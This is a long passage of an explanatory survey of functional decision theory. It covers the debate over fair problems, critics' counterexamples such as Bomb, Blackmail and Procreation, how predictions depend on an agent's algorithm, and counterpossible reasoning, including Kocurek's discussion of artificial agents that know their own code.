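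The condition is also hard to state exactly. Suppose someone has a copy of a follower of FDT and punishes anyone who does the same thing as the copy. The original always matches her copy, so she loses, while followers of other theories may escape. The punishment depends only on what people do, but Yudkowsky and Soares think the game is intuitively unfair to her. They would rather compare her results with those of a follower of CDT playing against his own copy. They admit they have no general way of converting a problem that is unfair to one theory into the matching problem for another.

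Schwarz objects that the three theories disagree about whether the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour. If "depends" includes evidential connections, EDT will often do better than FDT. A causal decision theorist will say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because what an agent earns also depends on the contents of the opaque box, which she can't control. Some reading of "depends" may put FDT ahead in many fair problems, but Schwarz thinks that reading is peculiar and tailored to FDT.

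His point becomes clearer if we ask which people a fair comparison should include:

| Who is compared | Newcomb's problem | XOR Blackmail | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the same evidence when they choose | One-boxers ahead by $979,000 | Payers ahead by $999,000 | EDT |
| People whose box or house is in the same state when they choose | Two-boxers ahead by $1,000 | Refusers ahead by $1,000 | CDT |
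| Groups that differ only in the rule they follow, counted from before the prediction | One-boxers ahead by $979,000 | Refusers ahead by $990 | FDT |

Each comparison gives everyone "the same chance" in a reasonable sense, but each favours the theory whose supporters already think that sense is the important one. Wells's requirement of equal opportunity has the same limitation. He defines people's circumstances as whatever their present acts can't causally affect, and an evidentialist or a follower of FDT could accept the term but reject his definition.

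Suppose fairness means that the payoffs depend only on what the agent's algorithm returns in the problem at hand. On this reading, FDT will be at least tied for first in every fair problem, provided the agent's graph is accurate, because it recommends whichever output wins the largest prize. Lewis's predictor who changes sides could not keep a promise to give the prize to people whose algorithms return whatever FDT forbids, since FDT would then recommend the output that wins it. It is therefore unsurprising that Yudkowsky and Soares have found no fair problem in which FDT loses, and this gives FDT little independent support.

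### What can a chosen set of problems prove?

One real strength of FDT's record on the opening table is that it is never behind in any row, so no weighting of these problems can put it behind either rival. The ranking of EDT against CDT, by contrast, depends on how often people meet each problem. EDT gains $979,000 over CDT in Newcomb's problem and loses $990 in XOR Blackmail, so someone who faced only these two would have to face XOR Blackmail about 989 times for each Newcomb's problem before CDT caught up.

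But adding a single problem to the table could change this. If an examiner fined followers of FDT, and people met her often enough, FDT would come last. A similar problem could be devised for any theory. A list of problems therefore can't establish that a theory is best overall unless there is a reason for including those problems and excluding others, apart from how well the favoured theory does in them.

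Yudkowsky and Soares raise a version of this worry. A critic might say that followers of FDT act on the delusion that they can control mathematical functions and past events, and that hand-picked problems reward this delusion. They reply that the same charge applies to CDT. A deterministic agent can take only one act, but CDT requires her to imagine taking others, just as FDT requires her to imagine that a function returns a different output. This answers the charge of delusion, but it doesn't show that the selected problems are representative. They say they would prefer a general measure for comparing theories, and acknowledge that they don't yet know how to formally define an optimal decision theory.

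A hand-picked problem can still serve as a counterexample. If a theory claims to be right about every choice, one clear case of bad advice refutes it, however rare the case. *Cheating Death in Damascus* mostly argues this way. The payoffs make the bad advice vivid, but the argument depends on readers agreeing that the advice is bad. Someone who thinks it is rational to refuse Rhinehart's coin won't change her mind when told that people who refuse it die more often, because she already knew that.

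For an engineer, it matters how common the problems are. Schwarz thinks Newcomb's problem almost never comes up. Yudkowsky and Soares think problems like it are common, because people constantly predict one another when they make agreements, threats and alliances. They expect artificial agents to face them even more often, since programs are easier to copy than human brains and often easier to predict.

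## Are there problems in which followers of functional decision theory lose?

Critics of FDT have described problems in which its followers knowingly choose the worse of two outcomes. Schwarz published objections to Yudkowsky and Soares's paper in 2018, including cases he calls Blackmail and Procreation. MacAskill added a more extreme case, Bomb, in 2019. In most of these problems, the agent already knows the prediction when she chooses. CDT and EDT then recommend the same act, because her choice gives her no further evidence about the prediction.

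### The hitchhiker and the transparent boxes

Supporters of FDT have their own case in which acting against such knowledge seems sensible. In Parfit's Hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce the deal but detects lies with 99 percent accuracy. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that dying would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000.

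Once she is safely in the city, a follower of CDT or EDT keeps her money, because paying would just make her $1,000 poorer. She can foresee this in the desert, so she can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver usually leaves her to die. A follower of FDT asks what would happen if her procedure returned "pay" on reaching the city. The average losses are:

- someone who would pay: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990
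- someone who wouldn't: 0.01 × $0 + 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

So she pays. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this is the transparent Newcomb problem in a different setting. Being rescued corresponds to finding box B full, and paying the driver corresponds to leaving the other $1,000 behind. The better policy is ahead by $979,010 in both problems.

Even so, many people would pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people take both boxes because the visible money distracts them, and pay the driver because they are reluctant to betray someone who saved their life. They conclude that intuitions this sensitive to framing deserve little trust. But their explanation also weakens the hitchhiker problem as evidence for FDT, because gratitude may make paying seem rational.

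*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), a post on the blog Bentham's Bulldog, describes a predictor who puts everyone to sleep and wakes only the people she expects to cut off one of their own legs thirty years later. Her predictions are right 99.9 percent of the time. Suppose being awake is worth 100 to an agent who keeps both legs and 50 to one who cuts off a leg, and staying asleep is worth 0. People who would cut off a leg get an average of 0.999 × 50, or about 50, and people who wouldn't get an average of 0.001 × 100 = 0.1. FDT therefore tells the agent to cut off her leg, although she has been awake for thirty years and nobody will put her back to sleep if she refuses. The case has the same structure as the hitchhiker's, but the agent has no promise to keep and nobody to thank, and few people will find this advice as attractive as paying the driver.

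The transparent boxes can also leave a follower of FDT with nothing. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the predictor cares only about what the agent would do on seeing both boxes full, so an agent who finds box B empty takes the $1,000. Schwarz takes FDT to recommend leaving the $1,000 even then. He is right if the predictor fills box B only for people who she expects would leave the $1,000 on seeing box B empty. The agent's response to an empty box now determines what she is likely to find, and with a predictor who is right 99 percent of the time, her averages are:

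- leave the $1,000 on seeing box B empty: 0.99 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,990
- take it: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

Both lines assume that she takes both boxes if box B is full, which doesn't affect the prediction in this version. One time in a hundred, a follower of FDT sees that one box is empty and the other contains $1,000, and takes only the empty one.

### Blackmail

In Schwarz's Blackmail, the agent has committed an indiscretion that would ruin her if it became public. She can prevent this with a single payment of $1 to a blackmailer. Schwarz specifies that the blackmailer is extremely reliable at predicting how people will react, but not infallible, so a follower of FDT might find herself in this position. The agent is also rationally certain that she will never face a similar situation again, so refusing can't discourage future blackmailers.

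Under CDT and EDT, the blackmail victim should pay the dollar. Under FDT, she should refuse, because someone who would refuse is unlikely to face a demand. Schwarz calls this advice insane. He says the blackmailer has already made the demand, and not being blackmailed "isn't something you can choose".

As with the blackmail program, FDT's advice depends on how often the blackmailer mistakenly targets people who would refuse. If ruin would cost the agent $1,000,000, refusing a $1 demand is the better policy only if the blackmailer makes this mistake less than once in a million cases.

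So FDT gives its strangest advice only against predictors far more accurate than any known blackmailer. This doesn't answer Schwarz, who stipulated such a predictor. But he concedes that his objection won't persuade anyone who disagrees with him. He thinks it would be insane not to pay, while Yudkowsky and Soares think it would be irrational to pay, and neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

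### Bomb

In MacAskill's case, the agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent to find out which box she would take, and put the bomb in Left if and only if the prediction was Right. The predictor errs once in 10²⁴ cases, and left a note explaining that the prediction was Right and the bomb is therefore in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe. She has a happy life and will never face another predictor.

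CDT and EDT recommend paying the $100. FDT recommends Left because, if the agent's algorithm returned "Left", the simulation would have returned "Left" too, the box would almost certainly contain no bomb, and she would save $100.

MacAskill uses the case to show that FDT violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who is certain of the state of the world and of the utility each act would bring her should choose the act with the highest utility. The agent can see the bomb, so she is certain that Left means burning to death and Right means losing $100. Right has the higher utility, but under FDT she should take Left.

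One could object that nobody should be completely certain of anything she observes. MacAskill replies that an agent is certain of whatever belongs to her evidence, and that his argument would work just as well with a similar principle for near-certainty. He considers the advice to take Left much less plausible than the worst recommendations of CDT or EDT.

The story leaves out what the simulated agent saw, and FDT's advice depends on it. Suppose the simulation showed her an empty Left box. Anyone would take Left, so if she finds a bomb, the predictor must have made a mistake. Her choice on seeing the bomb did not influence the prediction, so under FDT, as under its rivals, she should pay the $100. A commenter on MacAskill's essay pointed this out. MacAskill gets the result he wants only if the simulation showed her the bomb and the note.

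### Counting from before the prediction

Suppose, then, that the predictor forecast what the agent would do on seeing a bomb, and let *D* be the amount in dollars at which she values not burning to death. Before the prediction, her two policies have these average costs:

- take Left even if it contains a bomb: *D*/10²⁴
- take Right if Left contains a bomb: almost exactly $100

Taking Left is the better policy unless *D* exceeds about $10²⁶. If ten billion people who always take Left each faced the problem once a second, one of them would burn about every three million years, and everyone else would keep their $100.

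Demski relies on this calculation in his comments on the critique. He compares someone who complains about seeing the bomb to a gambler who loses a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favor and then calls the bet irrational. Another commenter, Vaniver, who edited "Cheating Death in Damascus", compares MacAskill to someone who calls the passengers of a crashed plane morons for boarding it.

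These comparisons leave out the feature that troubles MacAskill, which is that the agent in Bomb already knows how things have turned out when making the choice. The gambler placed her bet and the passengers boarded their plane without knowing the outcome. A passenger who learned at the gate that her plane was going to crash would be foolish to board it.

Vaniver has a better example, which doesn't depend on a tiny probability. A good predictor offers an agent a bet on a fair coin. If she wins, she gets $200, but only if the predictor expects that she would have paid $100 had she lost. If she loses, nobody can force her to pay. Someone who would pay averages 0.5 × $200 − 0.5 × $100 = $50, while someone who would back out gets nothing either way. Suppose the agent has lost the toss. She should keep her $100 according to Guaranteed Payoffs, CDT and EDT, but pay according to FDT.

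Here a follower of FDT ends up in the losing position half the time, so FDT's supporters can't dismiss the case as nearly impossible. They have to defend paying by arguing that what matters is the average outcome as calculated before the toss. They have to defend taking Left in Bomb the same way. The predictor's low error rate makes Left a good policy, but it doesn't give someone who cares only about the world she can see a reason to take Left.

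MacAskill objects that judging acts by an agent's earlier credences gives absurd results in ordinary life. Suppose an agent used to think she preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has since tasted both and prefers hummus. By her earlier credences, avocado is the better choice. Demski answers that the earlier credences should rank policies, and that the best policy is to eat whichever sandwich she turns out to prefer, which uses what she learned from tasting. Following the best policy differs from acting on new information only when someone's earlier treatment of her depended on how she would respond to that information, as in Bomb and the transparent boxes.

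The extreme numbers in Bomb may also distort people's reactions to it. One commenter suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and making the predictor less accurate. If the predictor errs 5 percent of the time, then among 1,000 people who would take Left despite the fine, 50 pay $1,000 and the rest pay nothing, an average of $50. Among 1,000 people who would avoid the fine, 950 pay $100 and 50 find no fine on Left and pay nothing, an average of $95. Taking Left still violates Guaranteed Payoffs, but it no longer sounds absurd. Someone who rejects it even here objects to the principle behind FDT's advice, and not only to how horrific the original example is.

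A real person who saw the bomb would also have good reason to doubt the stated error rate. Suppose that before reading the note, she thought there was a 1 percent chance that the predictor errs 1 percent of the time. She would then put the chance of an error at about one in 10,000, and FDT would recommend Right if she values not burning to death at more than about $1 million. MacAskill can stipulate that she has no such doubts, but readers may find it hard to set aside their own doubts.

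### Could she be the simulation?

Some defenders of FDT reply that the agent can't know whether she is the real person or the predictor's simulation, which also saw a bomb and a note. If she is the simulation, choosing Left harms nobody and causes the predictor to leave the bomb out of the real box. One of MacAskill's commenters argued that, given the probabilities in the story, she is almost certainly the simulation and should therefore choose Left.

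That calculation assumes that she would take Left. The simulation always sees a bomb. If she would take Left, the real agent sees one only once in 10²⁴ cases, so anyone who sees a bomb is almost certainly the simulation. But if she would take Right, the simulation and the real agent both see bombs, and her chance of being the real one is about a half. Suppose she follows CDT and cares about what happens to the real agent. Taking Left looks safe to her if she is confident that she will take Left, but it looks like an even chance of burning to death if she is confident that she will take Right. She will therefore take whichever box she is confident she will take, so the simulation reply doesn't establish that she should take Left.

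The reply also requires her to care about someone else. *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* points out that a purely selfish simulation has no reason to save the real agent $100. It adds that if we stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, a conscious agent knows she is the real one. Critics of the post answered that if the agent can detect such a difference and act on it, the simulation no longer reliably predicts her choice. That answer works if her consciousness affects how she reasons, but a predictor could also forecast her choice without simulating her.

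A commenter on MacAskill's essay who normally uses updateless decision theory conceded part of this. He thought that the theory can't represent an agent who cares only about the individual she turns out to be, and that such an agent would reasonably take Right. Another commenter replied that, before opening her eyes, even this agent would bind herself to take Left. The first agreed, but said the agent could answer that she had made no such commitment, and he wasn't sure how to reply.

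### Procreation

In the problems so far, the agent benefits on average from being someone who follows FDT's advice. Schwarz designed Procreation as an exception. A man is deciding whether to have a child. He is certain that having one would make his life miserable. He has reason to believe his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. He values existing very highly, even if he is miserable.

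If FDT recommended staying childless, his father would probably have stayed childless, and the man would not exist. If it recommended having a child, he would exist and be miserable. Suppose that a childless life is worth 100 to him, a miserable life 40, and not existing 0, and that he is 90 percent sure that his father followed FDT. (If his father didn't, suppose he would have had a child anyway.) FDT then gives these values:

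- having a child: 40
- staying childless: 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 0 = 10

So if he follows FDT, he has a child and is miserable. Under CDT he stays childless, because he can't cause himself never to have been born. He also stays childless under EDT, since he already knows that he exists.

Someone who defends paying the driver can say that people who would refuse usually die in the desert. Nothing similar is true here, because the father's decision depended on his own rule, not on the son's. If an engineer could choose the son's decision rule while he was still a baby, she would choose CDT and give him a life worth 100 instead of 40. The son would do the same if he could bind himself in advance.

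This is a more serious difficulty for FDT than Bomb, because the appeal to good policies doesn't answer it. A supporter of FDT has to say that the son should treat his choice and his father's as two outputs of one function, as the twins do in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But the son already knows what his father did, like a twin who has watched the other cooperate and must now decide whether to do the same. FDT recommends cooperating there too, and a follower of CDT will say that this is the same mistake.

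A supporter could also object that the comparison is unfair, because the son would never have been born if everyone in the family had followed CDT. That is true, but from the son's point of view, it is a better argument for his father's choice than for his own.

### An agent with different desires

Schwarz's method of keeping CDT but changing what the agent cares about also works for the hitchhiker. A CDT agent who would feel worse about breaking her word than about losing $1,000 will pay the driver, and the driver can see that she intends to. She also satisfies Guaranteed Payoffs, because paying gives her the outcome she prefers.

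The method is much less attractive in Bomb. To make CDT recommend Left, an engineer would have to build an agent who would rather burn to death than pay $100. FDT recommends Left even to an agent with ordinary desires, which is what its critics object to.

MacAskill judges acts separately from characters, so on his view it can be rational to be a hitchhiker who pays and still irrational to pay. This agrees with most people's view of Bomb, but it means a rational hitchhiker should hope she will act irrationally when she reaches the city.

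### FDT as a theory of commitment

The argument continued on internet forums in the summer of 2026. The post on Bentham's Bulldog, from the end of June, says that benefits which depend on an agent's algorithm are irrelevant once she can see the bomb, and agrees with MacAskill that useful dispositions need not produce rational acts. It also reports that no academic decision theorist accepts FDT. It originally made an exception for Levinstein, but a correction says that he doesn't accept it either.

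Critics replied that the post assumes its conclusion, because if only benefits still available after the prediction count, then two-boxing is also correct in the original Newcomb's problem. One reader agreed that Bomb is a hard case and that talk of changing the past is a bad way to defend FDT, but thought the post dismissed the ideas behind the theory too quickly.

In July, another participant in the debate proposed reading FDT as a theory of commitment. Everyone agrees that it would be good to commit in advance to refusing blackmail or paying the driver. An agent could instead make a single general commitment now, to act as though she had already made every commitment it would have been good to make. When she later meets the blackmailer, she refuses out of loyalty to her earlier self. Decision theory would then describe which choices are rational, and the theory of commitment would describe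 when to make one's later self choose irrationally.

The proposal makes FDT's advice easier to understand, since people often act on resolutions they no longer feel like keeping. It also concedes most of what MacAskill wanted, because it treats taking Left as something a rational person might have bound herself to do, rather than as the rational act. Yudkowsky and Soares go further, holding that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to act as though one had. They object that followers of CDT would rewrite themselves to use another rule in future problems, whereas a follower of FDT holding a blackmail letter has no wish to switch to CDT. Some causal decision theorists, including Joyce, accept that rational agents may be inconsistent over time in this way.

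The two readings also give different advice when the prediction comes first. If MacAskill's long-dead predictor ran her simulation before the agent made any general commitment, a later commitment can't cause the bomb to be absent, so a follower of CDT has no reason to extend the commitment to this case. FDT recommends Left regardless of when the simulation took place. The same problem arises in Procreation, which needs no simulation, so the proposal's supporters can't dismiss it as unimportant in practice just because nobody has been simulating people so precisely. The father made his choice before the son could commit himself to anything, so if a commitment is worth making only for what it causes, the son is free to remain childless.

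## When does a prediction depend on your decision algorithm?

FDT disagrees with CDT only when the agent's graph has an arrow from the output of her algorithm to something her act doesn't cause. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing is better by $979,000 if the graph has an arrow to the prediction, and two-boxing is better by $1,000 if it doesn't. So a follower of FDT can't choose until she knows whether to draw the arrow.

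### A copy, a book and an eye colour

The question is easiest to decide if the predictor runs a copy of the agent. *Cheating Death in Damascus* gives one version of Random Coin in which Death runs a copy, or near copy, of the agent's decision procedure.

The entry in Death's appointment book depends on the agent's algorithm if someone worked out what she would do and wrote down the answer, even though the book itself computes nothing. Chris Leong (2019) notes in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* that subjunctive dependence can result from causation, as when one person solves an equation and tells another the answer.

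Levinstein and Soares go further and treat any reliable prediction by Death as dependent on the agent's decision algorithm. Their eye-colour predictor, against whom FDT takes both boxes, shows that reliability isn't enough. Of 1,000 blue-eyed people, 990 take both boxes and 10 take one, but she predicts that all 1,000 will take both. She is therefore right about every two-boxer and wrong about every one-boxer, whereas Death's book is correct both for people who stay and for people who flee.

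*Cheating Death in Damascus* says in a note that an agent can partly infer such dependencies from her conditional probabilities. That works here because, once she knows her eyes are blue, the box is no more likely to be full if she takes one box. But if every blue-eyed person took both boxes and every brown-eyed person took one, there would be no blue-eyed one-boxers to count. The predictor's record would look the same as a perfect simulator's, and the agent would have to find out how the predictor makes predictions.

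### The Scots and the English

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill argues that most predictors wouldn't run anything like the agent's algorithm. A predictor might know only the agent's nationality and rely on Scots tending to one-box and the English to two-box. She might know how the agent chose in the past. Or she might have painted the transparent box green, knowing that green is the agent's favourite colour and that he will struggle to leave it behind. On what MacAskill considers the natural reading, FDT treats all of these as mere correlations and recommends two-boxing, even though the intuition in favour of one-boxing was supposed to motivate the theory.

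Demski suggested that FDT's supporters accept two-boxing in such cases. He distinguishes problems in which the agent's act is evidence about the prediction from problems in which the prediction depends on her algorithm. With transparent boxes, the prediction depends on her algorithm even though her act gives her no new evidence about the prediction. He sees no reason why an act couldn't also be evidence about a prediction that doesn't depend on the agent's algorithm. MacAskill answers that FDT would then lose much of its appeal, because the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor made the forecast.

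That is hard to believe about nationality. Suppose the predictor fills box B for every Scot and for nobody English:

| | Takes one box | Takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Scottish | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| English | $0 | $1,000 |

An English one-boxer leaves with nothing. One of MacAskill's commenters pointed out that EDT might recommend two-boxing here too, as it does for someone who knows her own eye colour. So a person can consistently favour one-boxing in the usual Newcomb problem and two-boxing in this one. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a July 2026 post defending a modified FDT, adds that Scots who understand the predictor's method should take both boxes and collect $1,001,000.

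Predictions based on past behaviour are a harder case. If the agent's earlier choices came from the algorithm she has now, then supposing that it gives a different output today may also require supposing that she chose differently before, and that the prediction was different as a result. Whether it does depends on how much else she should suppose is different, and FDT has no general rule for that.

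Demski thinks that even a prediction based on nationality might depend somewhat on the agent's algorithm. Perhaps a tenth of her compatriots grew up reading the same fairy tale as she did, and it led them all to two-box. When she supposes that her algorithm returns "one-box", she may have to suppose that they one-box too. If the predictor goes by what most English people do, FDT's advice would then depend on how many of them two-box now. If 70 percent do, a switch by a tenth of the population would leave 60 percent two-boxing, and box B would stay empty. If only 55 percent do, the same switch would leave 45 percent two-boxing and fill the box.

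An agent who doesn't know the predictor's method can average over the possible graphs, as Levinstein and Soares allow. Let *c* be her credence that the prediction depends on her algorithm and is 99 percent accurate. Let *q* be her credence that box B is full if the prediction doesn't depend on it. Her options are worth:

- one-boxing: c × $990,000 + (1 − c) × q × $1,000,000
- two-boxing: c × $11,000 + (1 − c) × (q × $1,000,000 + $1,000)

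One-boxing is better when 979,000c > 1,000(1 − c), or when *c* is above about 0.001. With the usual prizes, the agent takes one box unless she is about 99.9 percent sure that the prediction doesn't depend on her algorithm. This limits MacAskill's objection, because FDT recommends two-boxing when she knows that the predictor uses nationality or eye colour, but not when she knows only that the predictor has a good record.

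### Where does a cause become a predictor?

MacAskill also objects that FDT makes a sharp distinction where none exists. Suppose some physical process, such as a brain lesion, both inclines people to one-box and causes money to appear in box B. FDT recommends two-boxing. Now suppose instead that someone examines the process, sees that it will make the agent one-box, and puts the money in the box. MacAskill presumes that FDT now recommends one-boxing, and he thinks it arbitrary that a go-between should matter so much.

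Vaniver replied that the go-between changes nothing. Having somebody read the lesion gives the agent's algorithm no more influence over it, so FDT recommends two-boxing in both cases. This seems right, since someone who reads a lesion is in the same position as someone who reads eye colour.

A gradual version of the objection is harder to answer. MacAskill imagines a series of Newcomb problems in which the process grows more complicated until it amounts to a predictor who reasons about the agent. At some point in the series, FDT's advice must switch from taking two boxes to taking one, and he finds it implausible that a tiny physical change could make the difference.

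Demski and Vaniver answer that ordinary decisions switch suddenly too. A traveller choosing the cheaper of two hotels may switch after a tiny rise in one price. But at that point the hotels are almost equally good, so she loses very little by choosing wrongly. By contrast, if dependence is all or nothing, one-boxing goes from being $1,000 worse than two-boxing to being $979,000 better in a single step.

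The comparison with hotels works only if dependence comes in degrees, which it might. According to *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a decent but imperfect approximation of the agent should still vary with her. Suppose that approximations match her output more often as they improve. One-boxing and two-boxing are then worth the same at a match rate of 50.05 percent, and one-boxing is worth more above that rate. The jump disappears, but only if someone can supply the missing account of similarity between algorithms.

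*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* accepts that the advice switches and argues that it should switch more than once. Against a predictor who goes by nationality, the agent takes both boxes. Against a shrewd judge of people who relies on gut feeling, she usually still takes both, because gut feeling picks up too little of her reasoning. Against a predictor who simulates her, she takes one box. But if she is clever enough to tell whether she is in the simulation, her best plan is to take one box in the simulation and both in reality.

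### Two calculators

Even when a predictor simulates the agent, it can be unclear whether it is running the agent's algorithm. MacAskill imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that prints a minus sign exactly where the ordinary one doesn't. For 6288 + 1048, the ordinary calculator shows 7336 and the foreign one shows −7336. The calculators run different algorithms if the minus sign means the same thing in both countries, but the same algorithm if people in the foreign country write it in front of positive numbers. MacAskill thinks there are just two physical processes, and no further fact about whether their algorithms are "really" the same. If so, FDT would recommend one-boxing under one interpretation of the predictor's simulation and two-boxing under another.

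A commenter answered that it doesn't matter what we call the outputs. Suppose the agent thinks in English and her simulation in French. If she concludes "two-box", the simulation prints "deux boîtes", and if she concludes "one-box", it prints "une boîte". The predictor fills box B if the simulation prints "une boîte". The agent therefore does better by concluding "one-box" than "two-box", whether or not a philosopher would call the two programs the same.

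*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* turns this answer into a definition. Let *f* and *g* be the functions that two processes compute, and let φ be a reversible way of relabelling inputs and outputs. The processes count as equivalent if

g = φ ∘ f ∘ φ⁻¹

In words, one can get *g*'s answer by translating the question into *f*'s notation, applying *f*, and translating the answer back. For the calculators, φ leaves the questions unchanged and reverses the sign of the answers. The two processes needn't match in everything they do. To cooperate with her twin, the agent needs to know only that they will either both cooperate or both defect.

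This deals with the calculators, but relabelling can also match unrelated things. MacAskill notes that on most accounts of computation, a physical process runs very many algorithms at once. If some part of the US economy happened to have the same structure as the agent's algorithm, then supposing that the algorithm gave a different output would mean supposing a different economy, and the change in the economy could outweigh the difference between taking one box and taking two. Demski agrees that a satisfactory account must not have this result, and calls the problem one of the main obstacles to finding such an account. He also thinks that whether a creature is suffering depends on which computation a process is running, so he needs there to be facts about this anyway, though needing them doesn't show that they exist.

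The pragmatic proposal tries to exclude the economy by making the act that CDT recommends the agent's default. She looks for processes that probably match her own decision-making, and she departs from the default only if she can use such a match to raise her expected utility. To find a match, she can compare two programs' code or search for inputs on which they give different answers. She can also test a predictor with randomised trials, for example by paying randomly chosen blue-eyed people to take one box. A predictor who goes by eye colour would get all of them wrong, while a good simulator would take the payment into account.

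Nobody has found a usable match between a person's brain and the US economy, so the agent ignores any that might exist. She also takes both boxes against a predictor who reads a gene that correlates 99.9 percent with two-boxing, because nothing suggests that the gene varies with her decision. On this proposal, two agents in the same situation may rightly choose differently if only one of them can find the match. That seems acceptable, since people with different evidence often ought to choose differently.

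### Supposing that a function returns something else

Suppose now that the predictor does run the agent's exact algorithm. To compare her options, a follower of FDT has to suppose that the algorithm returns an act it doesn't in fact return. Such a supposition is a counterpossible, a conditional whose "if" clause could not be true. Let the function return 0 for "one-box" and 1 for "two-box", and suppose that in Newcomb's problem it returns 0. When the agent evaluates two-boxing, she can reason as follows:

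1. The function returns 0. (This is a mathematical fact.)
2. The function returns 1. (This is her supposition.)
3. A function has only one value for each input, so 0 = 1.
4. Multiplying both sides by a million gives 0 = 1,000,000.
5. Therefore, a box containing no dollars contains a million dollars.

So if she two-boxed, box B would be both empty and full. Schwarz points out that mathematicians reason this way in proofs by contradiction. For example, they suppose there is a largest prime number and accept whatever follows until they reach an absurdity, then reject the supposition. If FDT's suppositions work like that, he says, it is equally true that the box would contain a round square.

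MacAskill reaches a similar conclusion by trying to picture the nearest world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Because the laws of nature rely on mathematics, he imagines a world with no atoms, no electrons and nothing of value, whereas the agent needed to imagine an ordinary room with an empty box.

The graph in *Cheating Death in Damascus* prevents the derivation, because intervening on the algorithm does not change arithmetic. But someone must first decide where the arrows go, and the supposition does little to settle this. *Contaminated Worlds Theory*, a speculative essay, lists several ways for 6288 + 1048 to differ from 7336. Addition might have a single exception, in which case 1 + 6288 + 1047 would still be 7336 and the grouping of the numbers would start to matter. The numeral "1048" might stand for another number. Or people might write the left side of an equation in base 10 and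 the right side in base 16. Each possibility would change different things elsewhere. Likewise, if FDT recommended two-boxing, it might differ from the actual FDT only in this problem, or it might be a different procedure altogether.

Schwarz raises the same difficulty about FDT's advice in other problems. If the agent supposes a different output in one problem, she needs to know whether the outputs in all other problems stay the same. If they don't, FDT may recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in another problem.

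The essay's own solution uses the contradictions to find FDT's recommendation. Only a false supposition about what FDT recommends allows someone to prove that 0 = 1, so if the agent could discard every supposition that leads to a contradiction, only the act that FDT really recommends would be left. But FDT is supposed to reach its recommendation by comparing the consequences of different outputs. If the agent discards the alternatives instead of evaluating them, she has nothing to compare, so there is no recommendation for her to find.

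Schwarz also doubts that the agent's credences would still be probabilities. While she supposes that her function returns "two-box", she presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic, which entails that the function returns "one-box". She would then give a credence of 1 to the axioms and 0 to something that follows from them, which the rules of probability forbid. These rules matter because expected utility is an average weighted by probabilities. If she gave a credence of 1 both to a full box and to an empty one, two-boxing would be worth $1,001,000 + $1,000 = $1,002,000, which is more than any outcome pays.

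Schwarz rejects Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that CDT, like FDT, involves impossible suppositions. When a causal decision theorist asks what would happen if someone took one box, she can imagine a person whose decision function returns "one-box", and such people are possible. Demski argued that CDT must also face the problem because physics is mathematics, but he withdrew the argument after another commenter objected. A physicist can ask how a system would develop from a state it was never in, and that question has a definite answer.

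### Which function is "my algorithm"?

In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek (2024) argues that most agents don't need to suppose anything impossible. Kocurek is a causal decision theorist but grants FDT's verdicts for the sake of argument.

The argument depends on an ambiguity in phrases like "my decision algorithm". Suppose the winning number in a lottery is 57. The winning number could have been even, because a different number could have won, but 57 could not have been even. Similarly, an agent could have used a different function, but the function she actually uses could not have returned a different value. If "my algorithm" means whichever algorithm she has, then "if my algorithm returned 'two-box'" describes a possible situation. Schwarz had asked why Yudkowsky and Soares didn't use a supposition of this kind, such as "I am the kind of agent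 who chooses this act".

In Newcomb's problem, the new reading gives the result supporters of FDT want. If the agent had used an algorithm that returned "two-box", the predictor would probably have noticed and left box B empty. In Death in Damascus, the book would have listed Aleppo if the agent's algorithm had returned "Aleppo", so she stays in Damascus. Kocurek adds that this reading suits most people better, because they don't know which function describes how they decide.

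Kocurek's reading also changes the theory more than these examples suggest. The predictor's forecast responds to the agent's algorithm through ordinary causes, such as a brain scan, but her twin's choice need not respond to it. If she had used a different algorithm, her twin might well have kept the old one, unless whatever changed her would have changed them both. Likewise, if two civilisations that never met each built a calculator, a different design for one wouldn't alter the other. This reading therefore makes FDT more like Spohn's version of CDT and weakens FDT's case for cooperating with the twin.

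The new reading does help with Schwarz's Procreation, however. If the son had used a different algorithm, his father would already have chosen using his own. The son can therefore stay childless without having to suppose that he would never have existed. But the father is linked to the son just as the twins are linked to each other, so a supporter of FDT can't easily use the new reading in Procreation without also accepting its unwelcome result for the twins.

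### Agents that know their own code

An agent must again suppose something impossible if she is certain which function she uses and would stay certain even while supposing a different output. For her, "whichever algorithm I have" and "this particular function" are equivalent. Kocurek thinks a few people might meet this condition, perhaps after years of therapy or brain scans, or because they are convinced they would follow one decision theory whatever it recommended. The condition is more plausible for an artificial agent that can read its own source code, and Kocurek notes that FDT's developers had artificial agents in mind from the start.

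For the problem to return, the agent must know its code and also hold that knowledge fixed while it supposes a different output. Otherwise, it could consider what would have happened if its programmer had written different code, just as a person who saw a coin land heads can imagine it landing tails. Schwarz assumes that Yudkowsky and Soares had a reason for this requirement, but says that they don't give it. The twin problem suggests that the reason may be cases where two copies of a program face each other. Each copy has to consider both acting differently, and it can do so by supposing that their shared function has a different output.

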